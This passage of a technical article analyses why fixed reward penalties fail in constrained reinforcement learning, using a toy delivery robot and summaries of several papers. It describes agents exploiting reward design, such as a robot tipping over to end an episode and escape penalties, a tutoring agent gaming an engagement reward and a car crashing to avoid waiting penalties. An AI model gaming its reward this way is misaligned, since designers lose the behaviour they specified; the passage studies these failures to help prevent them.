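on average, while staying scores 0. Any penalty above 0.033 makes staying the better choice. But the robot needs a penalty above 3.33 to prefer the footpath to cutting the corner, so the smallest penalty that produces the right final behaviour is 100 times too large for the beginner. With a penalty of 4, early training pushes the robot towards staying put. The more often it stays, the less experience it collects of the world outside, and it may never discover that the footpath would score 4.6.

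This outcome isn't inevitable, because most algorithms keep some randomness in the agent's actions, so it continues to leave the depot now and then. Small rewards for progress also help, because the agent can then earn something without reaching the office. The risk is greatest when the reward comes only after a long sequence of actions in which violations are common.

Random exploration during training can also make a good policy look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues trained a policy that picks its actions at random around an average, then tested it using only the average action. If this randomness adds 0.9 violations per episode to each of the delivery robot's routes during training, the footpath has one violation per episode instead of 0.1. Staying at the depot then scores higher once the penalty exceeds 5, rather than 50. Only penalties between 3.33 and 5 now produce the footpath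 policy, even though the finished robot would rarely commit a violation.

According to *Safety-Gymnasium*, a high starting value for an adaptive penalty makes exploration safer but may prevent the agent from completing the task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. A fixed penalty keeps its starting value throughout training, so that value must also work at the end.

When an agent becomes passive, lowering the penalty may be the wrong response. The designer can run another policy, such as a simple hand-written one or one trained with a smaller penalty, for some test episodes and score it with the current penalty. If it scores higher than the passive agent, training has failed to find the best policy for that reward. If nothing scores higher, the penalty may be too large. This check doesn't require another training run.

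### Ending the episode early

An agent can also avoid penalties by ending the episode. Suppose the delivery robot's episode ends if it tips over, and the designer hasn't penalized tipping over. The robot is halfway across the lawn, with two more stretches of grass between it and a delivery worth 10. Carrying on would earn it $10 - 2w$ from here, and tipping over would earn it 0. With a penalty of $w = 6$, carrying on is worth −2, so the robot does better by tipping over.

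The footpath is still the best route from the depot at this penalty, with a score of 4.4. But a robot that hasn't yet learned the footpath often ends up on the lawn, so it has many chances to learn that falling over stops the losses. If, early in training, it learns to fall over, it cuts short the episodes in which it might have found a better route.

In general, ending the episode pays if

$$w\,N > G$$

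where $G$ is the task return the agent can still expect and $N$ is the number of violations it can still expect, with discounting left aside. A detector that registers a violation at every step can make $N$ large. If a walking robot loses reward for each step on which its posture is wrong and has 500 steps to go, a penalty of 0.1 per step could cost it another 50. Falling over might be easier to learn than standing correctly.

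Task rewards can create the same incentive, as in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' chain of states, where entering the unsafe state saves a step.

Some designers end the episode as soon as the agent breaks the rule. This adds to the penalty if the agent would otherwise have gone on to earn reward, but makes breaking the rule more attractive if it would have gone on losing reward. The agent's expected future reward often changes from negative to positive as it learns, so the same design can encourage violations early in training and discourage them later. To remove the incentive, the designer has to make the penalty for ending the episode at least as large as the losses the agent could avoid by ending it.

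### A sufficient penalty that training did not follow

In Chen and colleagues' heating and cooling experiment, the competition's score weighted comfort about four times as heavily as their estimate of the shadow price required. They also trained agents on the same kind of problem to see whether a learned policy would keep the buildings comfortable.

A single small network controlled the airflow and reheating in every zone, and the search procedure from the earlier experiment chose the central settings. One agent learned from the competition's score, which applies a fixed penalty for discomfort, and another learned from the same score with an adaptive penalty instead. A projection replaced each of a third agent's actions with the nearest one that a temperature model predicted would keep the zone comfortable.

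Chen and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times for up to 400,000 steps. They also made two runs of 1.2 million steps each, which they later extended to 3 million. They tested the policies on four combinations of building and climate not used in training. The table gives the average comfort loss and total loss per step, in thousandths. The comfort figures include the weight of 0.6, and lower numbers are better.

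| Training steps | Fixed: comfort | Fixed: total | Adaptive: comfort | Adaptive: total | Projection: comfort | Projection: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.9 | 92.3 | 21.3 | 93.2 | 0.14 | 61.4 |
| 150,000 | 11.3 | 68.8 | 8.7 | 67.1 | 0.12 | 54.0 |
| 400,000 | 5.7 | 49.9 | 2.2 | 46.6 | 0.10 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 10.1 | 48.7 | 0.6 | 37.8 | 0.12 | 40.0 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 47.1 | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.13 | 57.2 |

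With the fixed penalty, comfort improved for the first 400,000 steps and then worsened almost to its starting level. The total loss hardly changed over the same period, because the agent used less energy as the rooms became less comfortable. In the two long runs, comfort loss rose by 11.1 between 1.2 million and 3 million steps, while energy and carbon costs fell by 12.7. That is a slight improvement in the competition's score, but the total fluctuated too much during training for such a small difference to be meaningful.

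The fixed penalty was large enough to favour a comfortable policy, but training failed to find one. At 3 million steps, the fixed-penalty agent's total loss was 47.1, of which energy and carbon made up 25.9. The adaptive agent's total was 28.0 on the same score, which the fixed-penalty agent was trained to improve, and energy and carbon made up 26.4 of it. The adaptive agent's energy and carbon loss was thus about 2% higher, but its comfort loss was less than a tenth of the fixed-penalty agent's.

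This comparison is more convincing than the shadow price estimate, which came from the solver and may not apply to a learned policy. It still rests on only two runs of each kind in one simulator. Chen and colleagues also submitted one policy of each type to the competition after 1.2 million steps, and the three types ranked in the same order on its hidden test buildings. The fixed penalty scored 0.0585, the projection 0.0499 and the adaptive penalty 0.0354. The solver did much better than all three, at about 0.012.

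Chen and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was too weak. At each step, the agent receives one reward for the whole building. If one zone gets too cold while the others are fine, the reward drops only a little and does not indicate which zone caused the drop. The adaptive penalty rose from 1 to between 19 and 30 times the competition's weight within 400,000 steps, so a loss of comfort had a larger effect on the reward.

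If they are right, a fixed penalty 20 or 30 times as large might also have worked, but they tried only one fixed size. A larger penalty would make discomfort count for more against changes in energy use, but it would not show the agent which zone was too cold, and it might bring back the problems of oversized penalties. The conjecture also implies that a designer who knew the exact shadow price could still choose too small a penalty, because the size needed for learning depends on how clearly violations show up in the reward.

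In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) worked with simulated walking robots under a limit on average motor torque. In the earlier method they set out to improve, a population of policies gathers experience for a separate learning agent. These policies survive based on task reward alone, so a penalty in the learner's reward does not affect which ones survive. Hu and colleagues found that adding either a fixed or an adaptive penalty to the learner's reward made it hard to balance reward against violations. They attribute this to the learner's experience, most of which came from policies that ignored the limit.

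### A large penalty for unfinished work

A penalty can also be too blunt to learn from. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated flying agents to collect data from ground sensors and then fly to set destinations. The agents lose 1 point of reward for every step, so the best policy finishes as quickly as possible. They must collect all the data and reach their destinations within a maximum number of steps per episode.

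Wu and colleagues compared three ways of treating agents that fail. One subtracts the same large penalty for every failure. Another subtracts nothing. The third subtracts an amount that grows with the data left to collect and with the time the agents would still need to reach their destinations. Wu and colleagues call this a Lagrangian penalty, but they describe no adjustment of its weights during training, so it is a graded penalty rather than an adaptive one. They trained agents 30 times with each method, using ten random seeds and three sets of training parameters:

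| Penalty for failing | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Same large amount for every failure | 105.8 ± 33.8 |
| None | 27.8 ± 0.7 |
| Graded by the work left | 18.1 ± 0.8 |

A failed run counts as taking the maximum number of steps, so the figure of 105.8 combines runs that finished slowly with runs that didn't finish. Wu and colleagues report neither the maximum nor the size of the large penalty, so readers can't tell how many runs failed or whether a more moderate penalty would have done better.

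The graded penalty has the advantage of rewarding agents for getting closer to success. Early in training almost every attempt fails, and a flat penalty is the same whether an agent was one sensor short or collected nothing. But the lack of guidance can't fully explain the flat penalty's poor result, because agents without a penalty didn't get that guidance either, and they finished in 27.8 steps.

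The size of the penalty was probably part of the problem. When a rare success changes the return by a huge amount, the algorithm's estimates of how good each action is can swing widely from one update to the next. The loss of 1 per step, which should teach the agents to hurry, is tiny by comparison. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits Massiani and colleagues' warning about arbitrarily large penalties.

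Agents without any penalty learned fastest but ended up with slower routes than those with the graded penalty, so designers still have reason to include penalties. A graded penalty shrinks as the agent gets closer to meeting a requirement, which gives the agent something to learn from before it succeeds. Designers can grade a penalty more easily for unfinished work, which can be measured by amount, than for a rule whose detector can only output 0 or 1.

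### A hundredfold change that made no difference

Olukola and Rahimi also trained a neural network to choose lessons in a simulated course of 25 concepts. The task reward measures how engaged the student is, and the aim is to stop the agent from keeping students engaged without teaching them. They tried adding an extra term to the reward at five sizes, from 0.05 to 5. Every size gave the same results as having no extra term. The return was always 34.79, and the score on an index of how badly the agent exploited the engagement reward did not change.

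Their explanation is that the term multiplies the student's gain in mastery at each step, which is close to zero in a course this long, so multiplying it by 5 instead of 0.05 still gives very little. If this is right, the experiment shows that a penalty is useless when the quantity it measures barely responds to the agent's actions, and that the remedy is a better detector.

There are reasons to doubt this reading. Elsewhere, Olukola and Rahimi describe the extra term as a penalty on two costs, one for insufficient progress, with a weight of 0.5, and one for engagement without learning, with a weight of 1. In a smaller course of 15 concepts, these costs were not negligible:

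| Policy | Engagement return | Insufficient progress | Engagement without learning | Score after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 34.64 | 0.917 | 27.14 | 7.04 |
| MC-CPO, the paper's own method | 32.73 | 0.871 | 23.14 | 9.15 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures. The policy that *MC-CPO* found scores clearly higher under the penalised reward, yet the agent trained with the penalty matched the unpenalised one in every reported digit, including the spread between runs. Training with different rewards would normally produce agents that differ at least slightly. Olukola and Rahimi say they checked that the penalty was active, but results this similar could also mean that it never reached the learning algorithm. The paper also reports the same baseline figures for one set of real student data as for the simulated course, without explaining why.

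A flat result over a wide range of penalty sizes can also have a harmless cause. All the sizes may lie between two switching points, as sizes between 3.33 and 50 do for the delivery robot. Recording how much reward the penalty removes per episode helps to tell these cases apart. If that amount grows in proportion to the penalty while behaviour stays the same, the agent is still breaking the rule and taking the penalty, and the next switching point may lie at a larger size. If the amount stays near zero although the agent visibly breaks the rule, the detector or the code is at fault, and changing the penalty size will not fix it.

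## Behaviour that no single penalty size produces

Tuning can fail even if training works perfectly, because the behaviour the designer wants may not be the best policy at any penalty size. Suppose the owner of the lawn will accept an average of 2 violations per episode from the delivery robot. Crossing the lawn earns 10 with 4 violations, and cutting the corner earns 8 with 1. Within that limit, the robot does best by crossing the lawn in one third of episodes and cutting the corner in the rest, which averages 2 violations and earns 8.67 per episode.

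The robot switches from the lawn to the corner at a penalty of 2/3, or about 0.67. At exactly that size, both routes score 7.33, and so does every mixture of the two. The mixture the owner wants is one of the best policies, but so is always crossing the lawn, which causes twice as many violations as the owner allows. Because every proportion scores the same, an algorithm could only arrive at one episode in three by luck.

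A cautious designer would set the penalty slightly above 2/3 and accept a robot that always cuts the corner. This leaves half of the allowed violations unused and gives up 0.67 of task return. The gap in return grows as the limit approaches 4. At a limit of 3.9, the best mixture earns 9.93, but the best policy that a fixed penalty can reliably produce within the limit still earns 8.

### Dents in the trade-off curve

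The robot's ideal mixture ties for the best score at one penalty size. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova, the wanted solution does not tie for the best score at any size. The task is to choose the $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ that minimizes the loss, $\cos x$, while keeping the amount of violation, $\sin x$, at or below a limit $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. As $x$ grows, the loss falls and the violation rises, so the solution is the largest $x$ that the limit allows, $\arcsin\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the loss there is 0.8.

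The penalised version minimises

$$\cos x + c\,\sin x$$

for some fixed $c$. The second derivative of this expression is negative throughout the range, so its graph is an arch, and the lowest point of an arch is at one of its ends. The value is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the best choice is $\pi/2$, where the violation is 1 and exceeds the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the best choice is 0, which has no violation but the largest possible loss. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie, and every point between them is worse.

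Setting $c$ to the shadow price doesn't help. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the shadow price is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2} = 0.75$. With $c = 0.75$, the ends have values of 1 and 0.75, while the wanted point has a value of $0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 1.25$, which is the highest and therefore worst value in the range.

Which points a penalty can select depends on the shape of the trade-off curve $V(d)$, the highest task return possible at each limit $d$. A penalty of size $w$ selects the point where $V(d) - wd$ is largest, which is where a ruler with slope $w$ would touch the curve if lowered onto it from above. If the curve bulges upwards, a ruler with the right slope can touch any point on it. But over a dent, the ruler rests on the rims and never reaches the points inside, so no penalty size selects them. The curve in the cosine example is one big dent. The robot's curve is straight between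 1 and 4 violations, so a ruler with slope 2/3 touches that whole stretch at once.

Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer can't check for a dent near the limit without knowing the curve there, and finding that part of the curve requires solving the constrained problem.

### Why reinforcement learning should have no dents

There is a serious objection to applying the cosine example to learning agents. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that a correct penalty size exists for constrained reinforcement learning in a precise sense. For a single rule with limit $d$, define

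$$g(w) = \max_{\pi}\,\bigl[J_R(\pi) - w\,(C(\pi) - d)\bigr]$$

A policy within the limit loses nothing from the second term, so $g(w)$ is never below $V(d)$. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest value of $g$ and $V(d)$. For the robot with a limit of 2, $g$ is smallest at $w = 2/3$, where it equals 8.67. This is also the value of $V(2)$, so the gap is zero. In the cosine example with $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the gap is 0.4.

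Paternain and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy keeps every rule with room to spare. Their proof uses the share of time an agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Return and violations are both weighted sums of these shares. Averaging the shares of any two policies, in any proportion, gives the shares of a third policy, whose return and violations are averages in the same proportion. The trade-off curve therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, so it has no dents.

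Choosing at random between solutions fills in the dents. In the cosine example, picking $\pi/2$ six times out of ten and 0 otherwise would give an average violation of 0.6 and an average loss of 0.4, half the loss of the best single $x$. This is acceptable only if the limit applies to the average. A robot that may average 2 violations per episode can mix its routes. But if a neural network must have at most half of its parameters active to fit on a device, alternating between a sparse network and a dense one is useless, because the dense one doesn't fit. The cosine example is therefore a better argument against fixed penalties in other kinds of deep learning than in reinforcement learning.

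For policies represented by neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy's action probabilities. They tested this in a grid world where the shortest path crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved the penalised problem exactly at each step. It reappeared when they made groups of cells share action probabilities, and grew with the size of the groups.

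They concede that most networks in use can't represent every distribution of actions, because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread. A robot steered by such a network can't easily choose at random whether to pass a tree on the left or the right, since the average of the two leads into the tree. Dents can therefore return in practice.

They can also return if the designer is unsure how the environment works. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies policies that must do well in the worst of several possible environments, and gives an example with a nonzero gap. In that example, the best penalised policy jumps from one extreme to the other at a single penalty size. The gap disappears when only one environment is possible.

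### The right value without the right policy

A zero gap guarantees that some penalty gives the right value, but training at that penalty can still give the wrong policy. At $w = 2/3$, always crossing the lawn scores $10 - \tfrac{2}{3}(4 - 2) = 8.67$ in the formula for $g$, the same as the return of the best policy within the limit. But a robot that always crosses breaks the limit in every episode.

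Two years after the zero-gap proof, the same four researchers proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that every solution of the constrained problem is among the best policies for the penalised reward at the correct multiplier. Policies that break the limit may also be among the best, so maximising the penalised reward at that multiplier may not solve the constrained problem.

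Their example is an agent that monitors two regions connected by a hub. From the hub it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the hub. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each region and a third at the hub.

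Suppose fixed rewards replace the two requirements, so that the agent earns 1 for each step at the hub, $\lambda_1$ for each step in region 1 and $\lambda_2$ for each step in region 2. If both region rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the hub, leaving too little for the regions, which together need two thirds. If either is above 1, the agent stays in the region with the higher reward. Only $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ makes the wanted policy optimal, but then every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal, including staying in region 1 forever.

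Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. A problem with a single reward always has a best policy that makes no random choices, whereas constrained problems often have only random solutions. At the correct multiplier, the non-random policy and the constrained solution must both be among the best, so they tie whenever the constrained solution has to be random. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much return or safety is lost because of the tie.

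Their remedy is to train one policy that takes the penalty weights as an input, then keep adjusting the weights while the agent operates. In the robot example, the penalty starts at 0.6. After each episode, it rises by 0.1 for every violation above 2 or falls by 0.1 for every violation below 2. The robot crosses the lawn in the first episode, raising the penalty to 0.8, then cuts the corner in the next two until the penalty is back at 0.6. This cycle repeats, so the robot crosses the lawn once every three episodes, as the owner wanted.

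Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs of 200,000 steps.

With one rule, a designer can get the same effect more simply. They can train one policy with a penalty just below the jump and another with a penalty just above it, measure their violation rates, and choose between them at random before each episode in the proportion that meets the limit. The designer still has to find the jump, and someone has to accept that the robot will, by design, cross the lawn on a third of its trips.

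### Charging only for the excess

The penalty on the excess that Zhang and colleagues use can also single out the mixture, because it leaves violations within the limit unpunished. In its simplest form, the designer maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\bigl(0,\; C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

where $\kappa$ is the penalty for each unit of average violation above the limit. If the robot crosses the lawn in a fraction $p$ of episodes, it earns $8 + 2p$ and averages $1 + 3p$ violations. Up to $p = 1/3$ the penalty is zero, so crossing the lawn more often is pure gain. Beyond that point, raising $p$ adds return at a rate of 2 and penalties at a rate of $3\kappa$. Any $\kappa$ above 2/3 therefore makes one third the best proportion. At $\kappa = 1$, for instance, each pure route scores 8 and the mixture scores 8.67.

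Keeping the robot within the limit depends on the sharp corner in this formula. If the designer squares the excess instead, the robot settles at $2 + 1/(3\kappa)$ violations for any $\kappa$ of at least 1/6, which is always over the limit. *CSPO* notes that only certain penalties with such corners can be exact at a finite size, and only under additional conditions.

Penalising the excess can also reach solutions inside a dent, but the penalty per unit of excess, $\kappa$, may have to be well above the shadow price. In the cosine example with $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the wanted point has a loss of 0.8 and no penalty, while $x = \pi/2$ has no loss and a penalty of $0.4\kappa$. So $\kappa$ must exceed 2, although the shadow price is 0.75. When $\kappa$ is between 0.75 and 2, the wanted point is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so an algorithm that improves $x$ in small steps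 finds it only from some starting points.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, use a penalty of this kind for each policy update. They prove that any penalty factor at or above the multiplier is enough, assuming the update problem is convex. They also worry that an agent that reaches its limit too early in training may get stuck with a poor policy, so their algorithm lets each update use only a fraction of the room left below the limit before the penalty starts. They report higher returns and tighter control of violations than with existing methods of the same type, but they change the penalty factor on a preset schedule during training, so their results aren't evidence for a fixed factor.

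*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* uses a fixed penalty factor of 5, but its algorithm has a second stage that corrects the policy's actions. The penalty therefore only has to produce a reasonable starting point.

Each violation during an update incurs the full penalty $\kappa$ if the estimated average is just above the limit, and no penalty if it is just below. The designer therefore can't write this penalty into the reward for a single step.

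### Counting violations within an episode

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, turn such a penalty into a per-step reward by giving the agent a running count of its violations. In one version, violations within the limit carry no penalty, and each one beyond it carries a penalty of $\kappa$. With a limit of 2, the robot's first two steps onto new grass are unpenalised, and the third and fourth carry a penalty of $\kappa$ each. The robot needs to see the count because the same step in the same place may be penalised in one episode and not in another, and without the count it couldn't tell why.

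This changes the problem because the count restarts in each episode. Crossing the lawn now scores $10 - 2\kappa$ and cutting the corner scores 8, whatever the robot does in other episodes. A mixture scores the average of the two, so the original difficulty remains, with a different switching point: the robot picks the lawn if $\kappa$ is below 1 and the corner if it is above. Jiang and colleagues prove that this version solves a problem that limits the average excess per episode, so an episode without violations can't make up for one with four.

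This is an improvement if the owner cares more about bad episodes than about the average. The count also lets an agent change its behaviour partway through an episode, for example by leaving the grass after its second violation if there is a route off it.

Jiang and colleagues' main version is harsher. Once an episode exceeds the limit, the agent pays for all of its violations, including those that were free at first. Crossing the lawn then scores $10 - 4\kappa$, so the robot switches to the corner at 0.5 instead of 0.67. Jiang and colleagues argue that the smaller penalty helps agents get within the limit sooner. They also prove that the policy keeps within the average limit if

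$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{\Psi^{*} - \Psi}{\phi^{*}}$$

Here $\Psi^{*}$ is the best return without any rule, and $\Psi$ is the best return if no episode may exceed the limit. $\phi^{*}$ is how far below the limit the policy with the most violations stays, counting only episodes within the limit. If we treat the corner route as incurring exactly one violation per episode, the robot's bound is $(10 - 8)/(2 - 1) = 2$, four times the penalty it needs. If some route incurred exactly 2 violations in every episode, $\phi^{*}$ would be zero and the formula would give no finite penalty.

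The theorem guarantees a policy within the limit, but not necessarily the best one. In Jiang and colleagues' own example, an agent chooses among three routes. Two have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The limit on average cost is 4, and the agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. An ordinary penalty keeps the agent within the limit once its size reaches 2.6, and their method does so once the size reaches 1.1. Both then produce the same policy, which takes the third route 80% of the time and earns an average reward of 4. Taking the third route only half the time would earn 5.5 with an average cost of exactly 4, but neither method finds this policy.

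In a grid world with pits, Jiang and colleagues got good results with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 10, while a penalty of 0.001 had almost the same effect as no penalty. This suggests that the size needn't be exact. But their algorithm also restricts the agent to actions whose predicted total cost is within the limit, so the results can't be credited to the penalty alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), states that the penalty's starting value and threshold may need tuning for each environment.

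### How often the problem matters

If the limit is zero and the agent can do the task without violations, the problem doesn't arise, because every sufficiently large penalty has the same best policies. The problem is also less serious when the agent has many routes that differ only slightly from one another. Suppose a robot can choose any violation rate $d$ and earns $5\sqrt{d}$. A penalty of 1.25 then has exactly one best policy, with 4 violations per episode, and a penalty 10% smaller gives about 4.9. Each limit has a penalty size that works, though the designer still has to find it. The problem is serious when there are only a few very different ways to do the task, such as two bridges or two routes.

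Real training results offer only indirect evidence. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) plotted average cost against penalty size for circling, reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. In all four tasks, the curve crossed the cost limit of 25 at some penalty size. This suggests that a suitable penalty exists but doesn't prove it, because the curves are smoothed averages over ten training runs. If half the runs at some size ended with a cost of 10 and half with 40, the average would be 25 although no agent was near it.

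In the circling task, new agents trained at the penalty size picked for this limit had an average cost of only 4.75, which gives some reason to suspect that cost drops suddenly near that size. Ordinary variation between runs, combined with a steep cost curve, could also explain the low average.

In the button-pressing and box-pushing tasks, adaptive penalties did better than the chosen fixed penalty. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the agents learned during training, so it may not mean that no fixed penalty could produce the best policy.

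Ramirez and colleagues' tuning experiments don't settle the matter either, since one search found a suitable size and they think a finer grid might have found one in the other. A direct test would be to train many agents at closely spaced penalty sizes around the limit and report each agent's violation rate separately. If the rate still jumped as the spacing shrank, and longer training didn't remove the jump, that would be good evidence that no size gives the wanted behaviour.

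## How rules interact when their penalties are added together

A penalty that works for one rule can stop working when the designer adds another, even if the first rule, its detector and its penalty stay the same. Suppose a cycle lane also runs from the delivery robot's depot to the office. The robot earns a task return of 9 by driving along it and never touches the grass. The city later bans robots from the lane, and a new detector registers three violations on each trip along it.

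Write $w_1$ for the grass penalty and $w_2$ for the lane penalty. While the grass rule is the only one, crossing the lawn scores $10 - 4w_1$ and the cycle lane scores 9, so any $w_1$ above 0.25 keeps the robot off the grass. The designer chooses 0.5. When the lane rule arrives, the designer adds a penalty of 2 for breaking it. The scores change as follows:

| Policy | $w_1 = 0.5$, no lane rule | $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 2$ | $w_1 = 4$, $w_2 = 2$ |
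|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | 8 | **8** | −6 |
| Take the cycle lane | **9** | 3 | 3 |
| Cut one corner | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Take the footpath | 4.95 | 4.95 | **4.6** |
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the lane penalty added, the robot leaves the cycle lane but goes back to crossing the lawn, with four grass violations per episode. A designer who measures only violations of the new rule will see them fall from three to zero and may think the work is finished.

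The old grass penalty was enough because the robot had another fast route, the cycle lane. With the cycle lane penalised, the alternative to the grass is the footpath, which earns much less. The grass penalty must now exceed 3.33, more than 13 times the 0.25 that was enough before. Setting $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = 2$ produces the footpath policy (last column).

Adjusting the new penalty alone can't fix this. With $w_1 = 0.5$, the robot stays in the cycle lane if $w_2$ is below 0.33 and crosses the lawn if $w_2$ is higher. The footpath is never the best route, because it scores 4.95 and the lawn scores 8, whatever the lane penalty is.

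The shadow price of the grass rule, which is the return the robot gains from one extra violation, depends on what else the robot is allowed to do. Ramirez and colleagues argue more generally that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it weights one requirement against the objective and the other requirements. Designers therefore have to choose the coefficients together.

### Accidental violations add up

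Rules can also interact when they forbid unrelated things. Suppose the robot must follow $n$ rules, each with a penalty of 10, and on the footpath it accidentally breaks each rule an average of 0.1 times per episode. Each rule lowers the footpath's score by 1, leaving $5 - n$. With five rules, the footpath ties with staying at the depot, and with six or more, the robot stays at the depot.

No single penalty is too large here. Under any one of these rules alone, the footpath would score 4 and the robot would make its deliveries. What matters is the total expected loss from accidents, which must stay below the task return:

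$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,a_i < G$$

where $a_i$ is the number of accidental violations of rule $i$ per episode and $G$ is the task return. For the robot, the penalty sizes must add up to less than 50.

This can leave no workable sizes. Suppose each rule forbids a shortcut as tempting as cutting the corner, with the same accidents under the other rules. Each penalty must then exceed 3.33. Fifteen such penalties add up to more than 50, so with fifteen or more rules, no choice of sizes makes the footpath the best policy. A limit of 0.5 violations per rule would allow the footpath however many rules there were.

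During training, this problem appears with fewer rules. In the earlier example of random exploration, the footpath had one violation per episode instead of 0.1. If each rule is violated once per episode and each penalty is 4, the footpath scores 1 with one rule and −3 with two, so adding the second rule makes staying at the depot look better.

### Overlapping rules penalise one act twice

Suppose the designer has one rule against driving on grass and another against leaving paved ground. Every step onto the lawn breaks both, so the robot loses $w_1 + w_2$. If both penalties are 2, the robot loses 4 for each step onto the lawn, and it takes the footpath.

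If someone later removes the paving rule because it seems redundant, the total penalty for cutting the corner falls to 2. Cutting the corner then scores 6 and taking the footpath scores 4.8. The robot returns to the grass because the grass penalty was never large enough by itself to keep it off.

When rules overlap, their combined penalty can also be too large. If only one of the two rules has a penalty of 30, the footpath scores 2. If both do, it scores −1 and the robot stays at the depot.

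Driving rewards can contain the same kind of overlap. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) subtract separate amounts when a simulated car leaves its lane and when it leaves the road. A car that drives off the road has normally left its lane too, so it incurs both penalties. A designer may want this, since leaving the road is worse, but the total penalty for leaving the road is then the sum of the two amounts.

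One way to avoid penalizing the same event twice is to apply only one of the penalties. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) does this when a driving episode ends. If the car crashes, for example, the reward at that step is only the crash penalty, without the terms for speed, comfort and traffic rules.

Overlapping limits don't have this problem. If both detectors register the same acts, allowing at most 0.5 grass violations and at most 0.5 departures from the pavement is no stricter than setting one of those limits. The overlap can still cause numerical trouble. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026), a paper on training with several limits, describes how updates become unstable when two rules require nearly the same change to the policy. Its method merges these nearly identical directions of change when it sets up the calculation but still enforces each limit separately.

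### Rules that cannot all be kept

Sometimes an agent can't do its task without breaking a rule. Suppose roadworks close the footpath and the corner, so the robot can reach the office only across the lawn or along the cycle lane. With the penalties that worked before, $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = 2$, the lawn scores −6, the cycle lane 3 and the depot 0, so the robot takes the cycle lane and drives among the cyclists.

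The designer chose penalties of 4 for the grass and 2 for the cycle lane because they made the footpath the best route, without deciding that protecting the grass matters more than keeping the lane clear. Penalties of 4 and 5 would also have made the footpath best, so the robot would behave the same way in every test with the footpath open. With the footpath closed, however, a lane penalty of 5 would give the cycle lane a score of −6, and the robot would wait at the depot.

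Comparing the penalty sizes doesn't reveal the ranking either. With $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 2.2$, the lane rule has the larger penalty, but the robot takes the cycle lane, which scores 2.4 against 2 for the lawn, because the choice also depends on how many times each route breaks a rule and how much reward it earns.

Abouelazm and colleagues give a more dangerous example from earlier work on driving rewards. An obstacle blocks the road, and a human driver would wait for as long as it stayed there. A learning agent that receives a small penalty for each step without progress may drive into the obstacle instead, because the penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for crashing.

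The delivery robot that tips over to escape further penalties has the same incentive. Raising the crash penalty only lengthens the wait the agent will accept to avoid a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues say adjusting the weights may reduce the problem but doesn't fully solve it. Their own reward has no penalty for running out of time and adds a graded penalty for risky positions, so the agent loses reward before it hits anything.

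Conflicts also affect individual training updates. Training on a penalised reward adds together the policy changes each penalty produces, weighted by penalty size. If one rule requires slower driving and another requires faster driving, the changes partly cancel, and a much larger penalty can outweigh the smaller one. Lim and Yoo describe both effects in methods with adaptive penalties. The same should happen with fixed penalties, which are added in the same way.

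The obvious remedy is to rank the rules explicitly. Censi and colleagues proposed doing this for automated driving in 2019 with what they called a rulebook. A rulebook lists the rules and their priorities, though some rules may remain unranked relative to each other. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies the main benefit as replacing hand-chosen weights with priorities. But most learning algorithms need a single reward, and converting priorities into one requires weights again.

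Bogdoll and colleagues' simulated car meets an obstacle in its lane and has to cross a solid line to get past, which German traffic law permits in such a case. Normally, the reward's coefficients for collisions, lane departures and road departures are all 1. Near an obstacle, the coefficients for lane and road departures fall to 0.1, so the car can leave its lane with only a small penalty. The reward also has hand-set scaling factors for individual rules.

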